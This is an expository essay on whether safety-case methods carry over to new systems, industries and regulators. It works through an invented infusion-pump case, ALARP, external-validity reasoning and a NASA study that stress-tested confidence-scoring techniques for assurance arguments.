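# Do safety-case methods transfer? Evidence across systems, industries, countries and organisations

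## What a safety case is and what can be carried to a new setting

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the case, and someone else, often a regulator, decides whether to accept it. Engineers use the wider term *assurance case* for the same kind of argument about any critical property, such as security. British nuclear and offshore operators wrote many of the early safety cases. Hospitals and carmakers have since adopted the idea, and researchers have proposed it for the most capable AI models. It is unclear whether practices developed for reactors and oil platforms also work in these newer settings.

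Every safety case has a claim about the system, some evidence, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. Older ways of assuring safety mostly left the argument out. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out that standards generally list the evidence a developer must produce, but leave the reader to guess why the committee thought it sufficient.

### A small safety case

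This invented example shows a complete safety case. A hospital wants to use an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, to give a painkiller on its adult surgical wards. In words, the safety case is as follows.

The pump is acceptably safe for giving this painkiller to adults on the surgical wards, where nurses trained on the pump set the rate. The hospital's staff know of two ways it could do serious harm. It could run faster than the set rate, or a nurse could key in too high a rate. If the pump guards against both, and there is no third way, it is acceptably safe. It guards against the first by cutting the flow within one second of exceeding the set rate, which it did for all 2,000 such faults that engineers forced on a test bench. It guards against the second by rejecting any rate above the adult maximum. A pharmacist checked the limit stored in the pump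 and tried to exceed it.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows the same argument as a diagram of labelled boxes. The table lists the boxes for the pump and their nearest equivalents in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the other common notation.

| GSN element | Text in the pump example | Nearest CAE element |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 (rectangle) | The pump is acceptably safe for giving the painkiller on the adult surgical wards | Claim |
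| Context C1 (rounded box) | Adult patients; nurses trained on this pump | Notes inside the claim |
| Context C2 (rounded box) | Hazard list: pump runs too fast; nurse keys in too high a rate | Notes inside the claim |
| Strategy S1 (parallelogram) | Argue over each hazard on the list | Argument |
| Assumption A1 (oval marked "A") | The list is complete | Side-claim |
| Goal G2 (rectangle) | The pump cuts the flow within one second of exceeding the set rate | Sub-claim |
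| Solution Sn1 (circle) | Bench-test report, 2,000 forced faults | Evidence |
| Goal G3 (rectangle) | The pump refuses any rate above the adult maximum | Sub-claim |
| Solution Sn2 (circle) | Pharmacist's check of the stored limit | Evidence |

Solid-headed arrows run from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its evidence. Hollow-headed arrows attach the context and the assumption. The diagram is useful mainly because it makes the argument easier to attack. A sceptical nurse would challenge A1, since a pump that stops in the night also harms the patient. The notation does not prevent that mistake. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) warns that using GSN does not make an argument true.

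CAE comes from the British consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes only three kinds of box, and case writers put scope and definitions inside the claim. The arrows run from the evidence up, the opposite direction to GSN's. Rushby sees a bigger difference in emphasis, with CAE putting more weight on justifying each step and GSN more on the overall structure, often joining a goal directly to its sub-goals with no stated reasoning. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises the newer form of CAE, in which a step usually also has a side-claim stating the conditions under which the reasoning holds.

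### Goals, rules and "reasonably practicable"

The law determines whether anyone has to write such an argument. Under *prescriptive* regulation, the law lists what an operator must do and inspectors check compliance. Many of these rules follow a particular disaster. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. Safety can improve greatly under such rules. Rushby cites British figures for steam boilers, which show 561 explosions and 636 deaths in the decade from 1866, but 317 explosions and 185 deaths in the decade from 1886. The safety laws were only part of the reason, as engineers were also building better boilers. However, lawmakers can only write rules for hazards they have already met.

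Under *goal-setting* regulation, the law states the result, and the operator chooses the means and argues that those means control the risk. A *safety-case regime* legally requires the operator to submit this argument as a safety case, which a regulator then accepts or rejects. In practice, regulation mixes goals with prescriptive rules. The government told Parliament that its planned offshore rules should mainly set goals, but that it still expected to need some detailed prescriptive ones (Hansard, 1990).

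A goal-setting law needs a standard for how much risk reduction is enough, and Britain's is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal defined it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An operator must reduce a risk further unless the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly out of proportion to the risk averted. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. The test is weighted towards safety, so an operator may have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. A hospital applying ALARP, for example, could not reject a second flow sensor for the pump just because the cost slightly exceeded the benefit.

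There is no formula for "grossly", and inspectors rarely need one. They usually compare the operator's controls with recognised good practice, and an operator who wants to do something else must show that it works at least as well. HSE reasons from first principles, sometimes with a formal cost-benefit analysis, when a technology is too new or complex to judge by good practice alone. So an established industry applying ALARP can rely on settled judgements that a new industry does not have, even if the legal wording is identical.

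Most safety-case practice developed in Britain over about forty years. The nuclear industry wrote safety cases for its designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and a 1965 law required them. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and this shaped the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An accident at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people that same year, and regulators began drafting what amounted to safety-case rules for hazardous sites. Offshore oil stayed under an older system until the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the central one, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, was a safety case for every installation. In *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety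 Regime Raises New Challenges*, Baily (1996) of HSE dates full implementation to November 1995. Safety cases were often long prose documents in which reviewers had to hunt for the argument, so in the 1990s researchers at York and Adelard developed GSN and CAE to lay it out. The practice then spread to defence, railways, aviation, cars and medical devices.

### Why transfer is a question at all

A sound safety case supports a claim about one system in one setting. Under the GSN standard, authors can assert a claim only in a specified context. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* similarly advises that "acceptably safe" on its own is a weaker claim than "acceptably safe" within a named operating concept. SCSC gives the example of a claim that has to hold seven days a week and a supporting argument that covers only Monday to Friday. The argument is sound for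 weekdays but doesn't support the full claim.

Anyone who moves a safety case, or part of one, to a new setting is also making a *transfer claim*, which is the claim that what worked in the source setting will work in the target setting. The *source setting* is the system, industry, country and organisation where the case or part was developed, and the *target setting* is where people want to use it next. Sometimes people make the transfer claim openly. CAE has a standard step called substitution, in which the author argues that a claim holds for one system because it holds for an equivalent one. US medical-device makers use the same style of argument to get new products cleared. The main task is then to show that the two are equivalent.

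The claim often stays hidden, partly because people disagree about what a context box does. Rushby reports that Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, distinguished three readings: a context box might assert that the system in operation matches the description, add background information, or define a term. Suppose a second hospital, which relies on agency nurses, copies the pump diagram. On the first reading, C1 is now false and the argument is broken, but if C1 only defines what "the wards" means, it gives the hospital no reason to question the copied argument.

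### Five things that can move

People who talk about transferring safety-case practice may have any of five things in mind, and the pump shows how differently they behave.

The most literal thing to carry over is the *finished argument*. If the hospital moves its pump to the children's ward, the argument fails because the adult maximum in G3 could kill a child. The bench test still shows that the pump cuts the flow within a second, but someone would have to check whether a second is short enough for an infant.

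A *piece of evidence* can fail even when the setting and the argument stay the same. If the pump remains on the adult wards but the manufacturer fits a slower processor, the wording of the argument doesn't change. But the engineers tested the old processor, and the cut-off may now take longer. SCSC gives this kind of processor mismatch as its example of an error subtler than the ones people usually put on checklists.

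Removing the particulars from a safety case leaves an *argument pattern*, a reusable structure with blanks: this device is acceptably safe in this setting because it controls each of these hazards. A ventilator maker could fill in the blanks without reusing any of the pump's evidence. This pattern fails when harm comes from the way parts interact. Rushby gives the example of an aeroplane, which nobody can show to be safe by showing separately that its wheels, rudder and wings are safe. Under the GSN standard, whoever writes a pattern should therefore state where it applies and what it assumes. Rushby thinks this is much harder to do for a whole argument than for a single step. He still wants more use of shared patterns, because a one-off safety case may have hardly any readers besides its authors and the regulator, and people who want a system to be safe are bad at spotting flaws in their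 own reasoning.

A *safety-case method* is a repeatable way of building, reviewing or scoring safety cases. The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems is an example. It takes developers through numbered activities, and the last three are to plan the verification, carry it out, and fill in an argument pattern with the results. For the pump, the method might be that nurses and engineers list the hazards together, one of them fills in the pattern, and an outsider looks for flaws in the argument. If another hospital did all this for a different device, the method would have transferred, even if the hazards and the argument were different. But a hospital with no engineers could fill in the same pattern and miss the worst hazard because nobody involved knew how the device fails.

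The largest thing that can be carried over is a whole *regime*. A country can copy the law that makes hospitals submit safety cases, but it also needs inspectors who can recognise a bad argument and are free to reject it. Regulators moved to safety cases largely to stop operators from just ticking boxes, and inspectors who only check that a document exists would bring that habit back. Legal terms can also change meaning. Some countries that have borrowed "reasonably practicable" may apply it without the British test of gross disproportion. A single hospital can still use the method well without a law requiring it.

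A finished argument has to include a written statement of its context, but methods and regimes usually come without one. If a method or regime worked because the reviewers were experienced or the accident records were good, the manual may not mention it. Working this out requires a *process theory*, an account of the steps by which the method produces its effect and what each step needs.

### Reproduction and adoption

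Advocates of a method tend to offer two kinds of reassurance, both useful but neither sufficient. One is *independent reproduction*, in which people who did not develop the method apply it to see whether they get the reported result. The other is *institutional adoption*, in which a regulator, standards body or company makes the method part of its required practice.

Suppose a second, independent team uses the same method to build a safety case for the pump and finds the same two hazards. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the inventors' skill, but weak evidence that the hazard list is complete, since the method may never prompt anyone to ask what happens when the pump stops. If both teams studied the same pump on the same wards, their agreement is no evidence about the children's ward.

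Adoption is weaker still as evidence that a method works, because institutions adopt methods for many reasons, including to be seen to act after a disaster. The US Food and Drug Administration requires safety cases for infusion pumps, as Rushby notes, but the requirement alone does not show whether fewer patients receive overdoses. Similarly, HSE inspectors may not treat a strict standard as ALARP merely because a few employers follow it. HSE has to evaluate the practice first. A required safety case can also be bad, as the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found.

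Accident figures from after the adoption would be better evidence, and offshore oil has some. Rushby writes that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases. But this is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group, and other things changed too. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, operators fitted another 57 subsea isolation systems after Piper Alpha, at a cost of more than £250m. Some of the fall may be due to that equipment, but operators decided to buy it after carrying out safety assessments, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the new way of thinking.

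Even a long and excellent safety record in one setting does not show that a method will work in another. DO-178C is the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, and as of 2015 investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements. Rushby still doubts how much that record is worth for new kinds of aviation system, such as those that link aircraft closely to computers on the ground.

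## What must be true for a method to transfer

A method's good record in one setting is a reason to use it in another only if someone can explain what produced that record. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, nobody can yet do this well for safety cases. They were criticising their own field, as all three were at the University of York, where much of it began.

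A search for serious research on whether the money and effort that go into a safety case would do more good elsewhere found very little. The main study, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA, relied on published papers and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports on big projects are, in their view, little more than detailed anecdotes about systems too different to compare. The gap is understandable, because companies seldom publish their safety cases, funding for this research is scarce, and the accidents a safety case should prevent are very rare. Buhl and colleagues, who want safety cases for the most capable AI models, concede the same lack of evidence in a passage quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, though they add that most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

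Habli and colleagues note that weak evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. They also think "do safety cases work?" is a poor question, because writing a safety case always affects a project. At the very least, it takes money from other safety work and leaves engineers with the impression that the work was worthwhile. So there is little point in testing whether safety cases have any effect at all. A useful study would compare them with other ways of spending the same money, to find out where, when and how they do better.

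One alternative to a safety case is a highly prescriptive standard written for a single industry, but the evidence for such standards is no better. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, but that researchers know little about whether the standards for such software "work", or even what that would mean.

### Explaining how a method works

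Most claims for safety cases have the form "using X improves Y". Habli and colleagues call this a *variance theory* because it describes how one property varies with another. Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, tried to make such claims specific enough to test. By Habli and colleagues' account, each of these hypotheses names a form of argument, an actor, a kind of value the argument gives that actor, and an alternative that would give less of it. For the infusion pump, one hypothesis might be that a GSN diagram gives the pharmacist a better grasp of the pump's hazards than a table does, which a researcher could test in an afternoon with twenty pharmacists and the two documents.

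Habli and colleagues find these hypotheses more testable than the earlier broad claims, but object that they don't fit together into a single account and that the template has no blank for the type of system or the context. A result for pharmacists and pumps might not hold for pharmacists and ventilators, and readers couldn't tell this from the hypothesis.

They also want a process theory. For the pump, the process might start with a nurse and an engineer drawing the diagram and noticing that they have no evidence for the claim about the rate limit. They ask the pharmacist to check it. The pharmacist finds that the stored limit is wrong, the manufacturer corrects it, and fewer patients receive overdoses. Researchers can check each of these links separately, without waiting years for overdose figures. They can also see what each link requires, such as a manufacturer who responds when told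 about the problem for the last one.

People who favour safety cases disagree about how they help. In the slides *Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011), one of the York researchers behind GSN, says the main problem is that developers know more about their product than regulators do, and that the evidence is scattered. An explicit argument helps an outsider judge whether anything is missing. On this theory, most of the benefit comes when someone other than the developer reads the case.

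The benefit of a safety case might instead come from writing it. In slides for a talk on whether AI would do any better, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes people who produce good assurance cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. A tool that drafts the argument for engineers is an improvement if the struggle only adds labour, but it may remove the benefit if the struggle is how they come to understand their system. Habli and colleagues raise a similar doubt about automation, since researchers often treat manual work on safety cases as a weakness to fix although nobody has established how much of the value comes from it.

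Safety cases could also, in theory, do harm. Arguing in writing that a system is safe may make people worse at noticing why it isn't, and reading the argument may do the same to reviewers. In a 2014 thread on the System Safety mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a participant summarising the arguments included the possibility that explicit arguments increase confirmation bias and so make good review harder. Habli and colleagues consider this a credible criticism and want studies that test favourable and unfavourable theories against each other.

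Whether the benefit of a safety case comes from reading it or writing it makes a practical difference to transfer. Suppose a hospital with no safety engineers pays a consultant to write the safety case for a pump. If the benefit comes from reading, the hospital loses little. If it comes from writing, the benefit goes to the consultant, who learns how the pump fails and takes that knowledge to the next client.

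A good study would change how much people believe one theory over another, or add a condition to a theory. Habli and colleagues give hypothetical findings that would be conditions on transfer. A method might work only when developers expect a regulator to review their case rigorously. Designers might change their minds when safety-case writers uncover ambiguities, but mostly when the designers respect the writers.

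Inventors of a method more often offer an illustrative example, such as a made-up pump. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that this was usual for techniques that score confidence. Habli and colleagues accept that such examples help to explain a method, but say that they have no *external validity*. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), following Shadish, Cook and Campbell, defines external validity as how far a causal relationship holds when the people, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. An invented example has no real people or settings. Even so, Hawkins, one of the three York authors, later demonstrated his own method on a simple illustrative infusion pump in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

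### An example from aircraft software

Habli and colleagues show what a testable theory might look like, starting from the McDermid Square, a diagram from the 2007 issue of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56. Its two axes are how unfamiliar the problem is and how unfamiliar the solution is. As either increases, the safety case needs more argument, evidence and independence.

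As it stands the square is advice about how much to write. To get a prediction out of it, Habli and colleagues use a *logic model*, a tool from social science that sets out the supposed causal links from an activity to its results, along with the circumstances that might affect them. Their model concerns software on board an aircraft. The developers must justify confidence that the software does its job safely, and they can choose one or more of these approaches:

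- write a software safety case in GSN, using a commercial tool
- keep a detailed hazard log, a table showing that every risk is low or tolerable
- produce the documents that DO-178C calls for, including a free-text summary of what the developers accomplished

Only the GSN safety case contains an explicit argument. Habli and colleagues include the other two because they might lead to the same outcome, which makes the comparison fair.

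The outcomes come at two stages. In the medium term, the engineers and assessors should better understand and control how software failures contribute to hazards, which researchers could gauge through surveys, interviews and observation. In the long term, there should be fewer safety events caused by software over five years of operation, which they could count from safety reports. The model also lists circumstances that could strengthen or weaken these effects:

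- the complexity of the system and of its environment
- the novelty of the system, and how critical it is to safety
- the stability of the domain
- prescriptive regulation
- the independence of safety staff from developers
- the maturity of the organisation's safety management
- the mix of disciplines involved

Habli and colleagues then apply the model to software that controls the wheel brakes of a piloted commercial aircraft by fixed rules, and to software that steers an unmanned aircraft around the airport autonomously. They suggest that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference to the braking software but would eventually reduce safety events for the taxiing software. This is plausible because engineers have plenty of experience with wheel brakes, and standards include much of it, so an explicit argument mostly repeats what they already know. Autonomous taxiing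 has no comparable body of experience, so engineers have to work out for themselves why their evidence is enough.

More rigour could also backfire. Habli and colleagues suggest that mathematical notation might make it harder for the people involved to talk to each other and hide doubts that are difficult to formalise. Graydon similarly worries in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that a formal argument reaches a smaller audience.

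Habli and colleagues did not carry out this study, and they doubt that industry would pay for it, because senior managers are unlikely to approve doing the same assurance work twice just for a comparison. They would prefer experiments but expect to have to rely on case studies in real companies. There may also be almost no room to improve the five-year outcome in the braking example, because airliner software already has such a good record. A study could find no difference between the three approaches because they are equally good, or because five years was far too short. Much would then depend on the medium-term outcome, and on whether engineers who understand their software better have fewer accidents.

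### Different things under one name

Statisticians who apply a trial's results to a new population usually assume that both groups get the same treatment. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists this among the formal conditions for applying results in this way. The assumption is usually easy to check for a pill but much harder to check for safety cases, because people mean different things by the term. Graydon described this problem in a 2017 paper on the field's "many conflicting visions".

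People disagree about what belongs in a safety case. If engineers simulate a hazard, some people would count the simulation as part of the case and others as an input to it. Industries also count their safety cases differently. One participant in the 2014 mailing-list thread noted that a single military system might need many safety cases, one for each use in each environment, unlike an offshore installation or a British railway. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) still has the definition he was discussing. *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023) explains that the word "evidence" also causes confusion, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the meanings have diverged again in work on frontier AI.

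Before using offshore results to support safety cases in hospitals, it helps to check whether the hospitals would be doing the same thing. Offshore, "safety case" may cover the hazard studies, the argument, the regulator's questions and the equipment the operator bought as a result. A hospital that copies only the document has adopted a different method, so if its patients are no safer afterwards, that isn't evidence against what the oil companies did.

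### Where the process can break

The accounts above can be combined into a simple process theory of how a safety-case method makes a system safer:

1. People who know the system work out how it could cause harm.
2. They write the argument, and discover gaps when they try to support each claim.
3. Someone independent reads it and finds flaws that the authors missed.
4. Someone with enough authority and money fixes the problems, or keeps the system out of use.
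5. The authors update the argument as the system and its use change.

This theory is rough and may be wrong in places, but transfer claims can be tested against it. The table lists seven ways a target setting can differ from the source, each with a step that could fail and an observation that would reveal the failure.

| What differs | How a step could break | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
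| System: novelty, complexity, rate of change | Step 1: engineers cannot foresee how the system fails, or it changes before they finish | Tests turn up kinds of failure that the safety case never mentions |
| Hazards | Step 1: the method's prompts suit only the source setting's kinds of accident | A second team using another technique finds serious hazards missing from the list |
| Industry | Step 3: reviewers have no accident records or settled good practice for comparison | Competent reviewers disagree about whether the same evidence is enough |
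| Law and regulator | Step 3: nobody outside the company has the skill or legal power to reject a bad case | Inspectors accept a trial case that contains deliberate errors |
| Organisation: skill, independence, power to fix problems | Step 4: the people who find a flaw cannot get anyone to act on it | The same hazards stay open from one edition to the next |
| People applying the method | Step 2: authors fill in the template without the inventors' background knowledge | New users miss flaws that the inventors find in the same case |
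| Time | Step 5: authors copy old text, and the argument drifts away from the system | The system has changed since the last edition but the argument has not |

Differences between people are especially easy to overlook. *Safety Case Development*, an early account of industrial practice, describes projects whose safety cases depended on a few key individuals. These people knew the assumptions behind the design but never wrote down much of what they knew. Another company that copies such a safety case won't have those people or their unwritten knowledge.

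A difference in law can remove one benefit of a method and leave another. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) describes two uses for a safety case, helping developers manage safety and helping regulators evaluate it. A country with no capable regulator would get only the first benefit, and anyone who looked only at how well inspectors judged the cases would wrongly conclude that the method had failed completely.

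The organisation matters most at step 4. A company that designs its own pump can change it, but a ward that buys one can usually only write to the manufacturer, change its own routines, or stop using the pump. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that hospital staff who tried the approach saw potential value in it but met many difficulties.

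A method that transfers well at first can stop working later. Writing a first safety case may get people in an organisation thinking about hazards they had never discussed, but by the fifth edition they may mostly be changing dates. The method itself also changes. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard had reached Issue 6 by the time of *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), so a result obtained under the 2007 issue applies to older requirements. Findings can become outdated even sooner when the product changes quickly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a result for one version of an AI model may not hold for another.

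Nobody could test every combination, since even two values for each of the seven would give 128 kinds of setting. A process theory helps to narrow them down. If a method relies on the regulator's review, it makes sense to test it first under a weak regulator. It also helps to change one thing at a time where possible. Suppose a method's inventors use it successfully on a car, and a group of nurses then fails with it on a pump. The system, hazards, industry, law, organisation and people have all changed, and any of them could have caused the failure.

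### Estimating performance in a new setting

Sometimes researchers already know how a method performs under different conditions, and the target setting simply has a different mix of those conditions. They can then work out what to expect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the correction is simple. Take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results. In their notation this is

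`P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)`

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The term "do(*x*)" means that someone actually gives people the treatment, as in an experiment, and doesn't just observe who happened to take it. For a safety-case method the same formula is

*expected performance in the target = sum over conditions z of (performance under z × share of z in the target)*

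Suppose, as an invented example, that a review method finds 80% of the flaws in safety cases when the hazards are familiar to the reviewers and 40% when the hazards are new. Each case has about the same number of flaws. In the source setting, 90% of the cases have familiar hazards. Out of 1,000 flaws, the method finds 720 of the 900 in familiar cases and 40 of the 100 in new ones, or 76% overall. In the target setting, only 20% of the cases have familiar hazards. The method finds 160 of the 200 flaws in familiar cases and 320 of the 800 in new ones, so its overall rate falls to 48% even though reviewers use it equally well in both settings.

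Whether the method transfers depends on how the alternatives would do, as well as on the figure's fall from 76% to 48%. For example, the only alternative might be a checklist that finds 85% of flaws when the hazards are familiar but only 10% when they are new.

| | Familiar hazards | New hazards | Source setting (90% familiar) | Target setting (20% familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review method | 80% | 40% | 76% | 48% |
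| Checklist | 85% | 10% | 77.5% | 25% |

The checklist is slightly better in the source setting and much worse in the target. So a method can perform worse in a new setting and still be a better choice there than it was in the source setting. Habli and colleagues similarly guess that, for the aircraft, an explicit argument adds little for wheel brakes, where the alternatives are strong, and may add a lot for autonomous taxiing, where they are weak.

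The formula requires that performance under each condition be the same in both settings and that the source include every condition that occurs in the target. Degtiar and Rose call these requirements *conditional exchangeability* and *positivity of selection*. Statisticians also call the second one *overlap*.

Exchangeability can fail when researchers record the wrong condition. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers in their trial didn't record age and used language skill, which correlates with age, as a stand-in. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age and respond differently to the treatment. Weighting by skill would then give the wrong answer.

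The review method could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its inventors called a hazard "familiar" if it was on their company's hazard list. Their reviewers had built that list over twenty years and had dealt with every hazard on it. The target company bought its list last month. Most of its hazards are familiar by that definition, but its reviewers have never dealt with them, so the 80% figure doesn't apply.

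More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the figures alone can't show why reviewers do better with listed hazards. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that researchers need to know the mechanisms by which two populations differ before they can choose the right formula. For a safety-case method, this knowledge has to come from the process theory. If the theory is that reviewers find flaws by remembering past failures, researchers should record the reviewers' experience and can ignore the list.

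### A wholly new kind of system

Overlap fails when some conditions in the target never occurred in the source. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) explains that neither reweighting nor measuring more about the existing cases can repair this. In one experiment it discusses, the government gave cash grants to randomly chosen groups of young adults in northern Uganda who had applied for them. The grants increased vocational training by 337 hours per person. When Huang reweighted the results to match the region's population by characteristics such as age, gender and education, the estimate dropped to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had filled in an application and passed a screening. Even if the researchers had measured everyone's motivation perfectly, the experiment would provide no information about what the money would do for people in the region who would never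 have applied.

Trials of safety-case methods are likely to have this problem too. The companies that let researchers study them are probably more interested in safety than most, and have staff with time to spare. Results from volunteers are weak evidence about companies that adopt a method only because a regulator requires it.

A method's record may not cover all the hazards of a wholly new kind of system. To continue the invented example, suppose that 10% of the flaws in the new system's safety cases concern familiar hazards, 40% concern new hazards of the sort that the reviewers met in the source, and 50% concern hazards unlike anything there, perhaps because the system alters its own behaviour after the review. The record covers only the first two groups. The method should find 80% of the flaws in the first group and 40% in the second, which are 8% and 16% of the total. It might find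 none or all of the flaws in the third group, so it could find anywhere from 24% to 74% of the total.

An analyst could easily miss this by leaving out the unprecedented hazards for lack of figures. The remaining mix would be 20% familiar and 80% new, which again gives 48%. That estimate is correct for the kinds of hazard the source covered, but using it for the whole system means guessing that the method does equally well on hazards nobody has seen.

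In Huang's analysis, the possible error in such a guess depends on how large the missing share is and how differently the method performs on it. If only 10% of the flaws were unprecedented and the rest kept the same mix, the range would be about 43% to 53%, which most people could accept.

Exchangeability may also fail for the new system. The reviewers found 40% of the flaws involving new hazards when they understood how the machine worked. If nobody can explain how the new system produces its behaviour, they may find only 20%, which would lower the range to between 16% and 66%. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when every mechanism might differ between the source and the target, experiments in the source don't help, and researchers have to work out the effect from scratch in the target.

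Usually something can still be done short of that. Huang suggests working backwards by asking how different the missing group would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose a regulator will not rely on any review method that finds fewer than 40% of flaws. If the 24% from the covered half still holds, the method has to find another 16% of the total in the unprecedented half, or 32% of the flaws there. That is only a little below the 40% it found for hazards that were merely new, so the regulator has reason to be nervous. The easiest way to check would be to plant flaws of the unprecedented kind in a real safety case for the new system and count how many the reviewers catch.

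## Independent re-runs and agreement between users

Graydon and Holloway's 2016 study for NASA is the clearest case of independent reproduction in the field. They examined *confidence assessment methods*, the procedures people use to judge how strongly a safety argument supports its conclusion, and they had not invented any of these methods. Their test was similar to planting flaws in a safety case.

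They collected twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Each technique calculates confidence in the conclusion from an assessor's opinions about the individual pieces of evidence. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which separates having evidence against a claim from having no evidence either way. The last takes a weighted average of scores.

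For each technique, Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the inventors' worked example. They then altered it to look for a case where the technique gives an implausible answer. They kept the inventors' own weights and rules wherever they could, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse.

They reproduced ten of the twelve examples and found counterexamples for nine of those ten. The three techniques without a counterexample had not passed a hard test, because two had no worked example that could be re-run and the third's example didn't allow plausible variations. Only two of the twelve techniques had been assessed empirically.

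Some of the ten also count as reproduced only in a loose sense. One paper left out the settings for its network, so Graydon and Holloway found them by trial and error and got within 0.9 percentage points of the published figures. Another left out some of its formulas, and they could repeat the calculation only because the inventors gave them access to the software. For a third, Graydon and Holloway's figures did not match the published ones, apparently because the inventors had used the wrong intermediate result in the last step. A hospital with only the papers would have struggled to apply any of these three methods.

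### A failed proof among twenty-one hazards

Ayoub and colleagues' technique, the one with the mismatched figures, also provides the counterexample that is easiest to follow. The assessor gives each piece of evidence three scores that add up to one. *Sufficiency* is how far the evidence supports the claim, *insufficiency* is how far it counts against the claim, and *uncertainty* is the rest. When an argument addresses a list of hazards one by one, the technique takes a weighted average over the hazards. Their example weights the hazards equally.

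That example has two hazards. Graydon and Holloway extend it to twenty-one. The designers have eliminated twenty of them, and a mathematical proof for each one scores 0.800 for sufficiency. The last hazard relies on testing and a fault tree analysis, which together score 0.815. The sufficiency of the whole argument is therefore

`(20 × 0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801`

Now suppose that someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that the proof doesn't show what it was meant to. Its sufficiency drops to 0.050 and its insufficiency rises to 0.900. The calculation becomes

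`(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765`

The inventors set no exact pass mark, but they reject an argument when its uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes. It loses less than four points when all the good evidence about one hazard is removed, and with a hundred hazards it would lose less than one. The method does no better if operating records show that the last hazard is happening far more often than the limit allows, since the overall sufficiency is then 0.777. Graydon and Holloway found this kind of masking in six of the twelve techniques.

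Graydon and Holloway also tried relabelling the hazards. An engineer might reasonably describe hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard, which changes nothing about the system or the evidence but leaves three hazards on the list, one of which has the failed proof. They report that sufficiency then falls to 0.079 and uncertainty rises to 0.868, so the technique rejects an argument it had accepted before the relabelling.

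Those two figures look like a slip, because they result from adding up the scores of three hazards and still dividing by 21. Dividing by three gives a sufficiency of 0.555, an insufficiency of 0.370 and an uncertainty of 0.075. Relabelling still moves the sufficiency by 21 points, which is far too much for a change of wording. But the uncertainty stays low, so the argument does not clearly fail the inventors' test, contrary to what Graydon and Holloway say.

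Other techniques failed in other ways:

- One asks whether there is information on the competence of the people who wrote the hazard log. Two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence would earn a confident yes.
- One considers how often a system fails separately from how badly it fails. It gives identical results for two systems although one carries about a million times the risk of the other.
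- One barely reacts to doubts about the hazard list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90% to 86%.
- One errs in the opposite direction because it multiplies confidence across hazards. An assessor with high confidence or better about each of twenty hazards ends up with very low confidence in the system.

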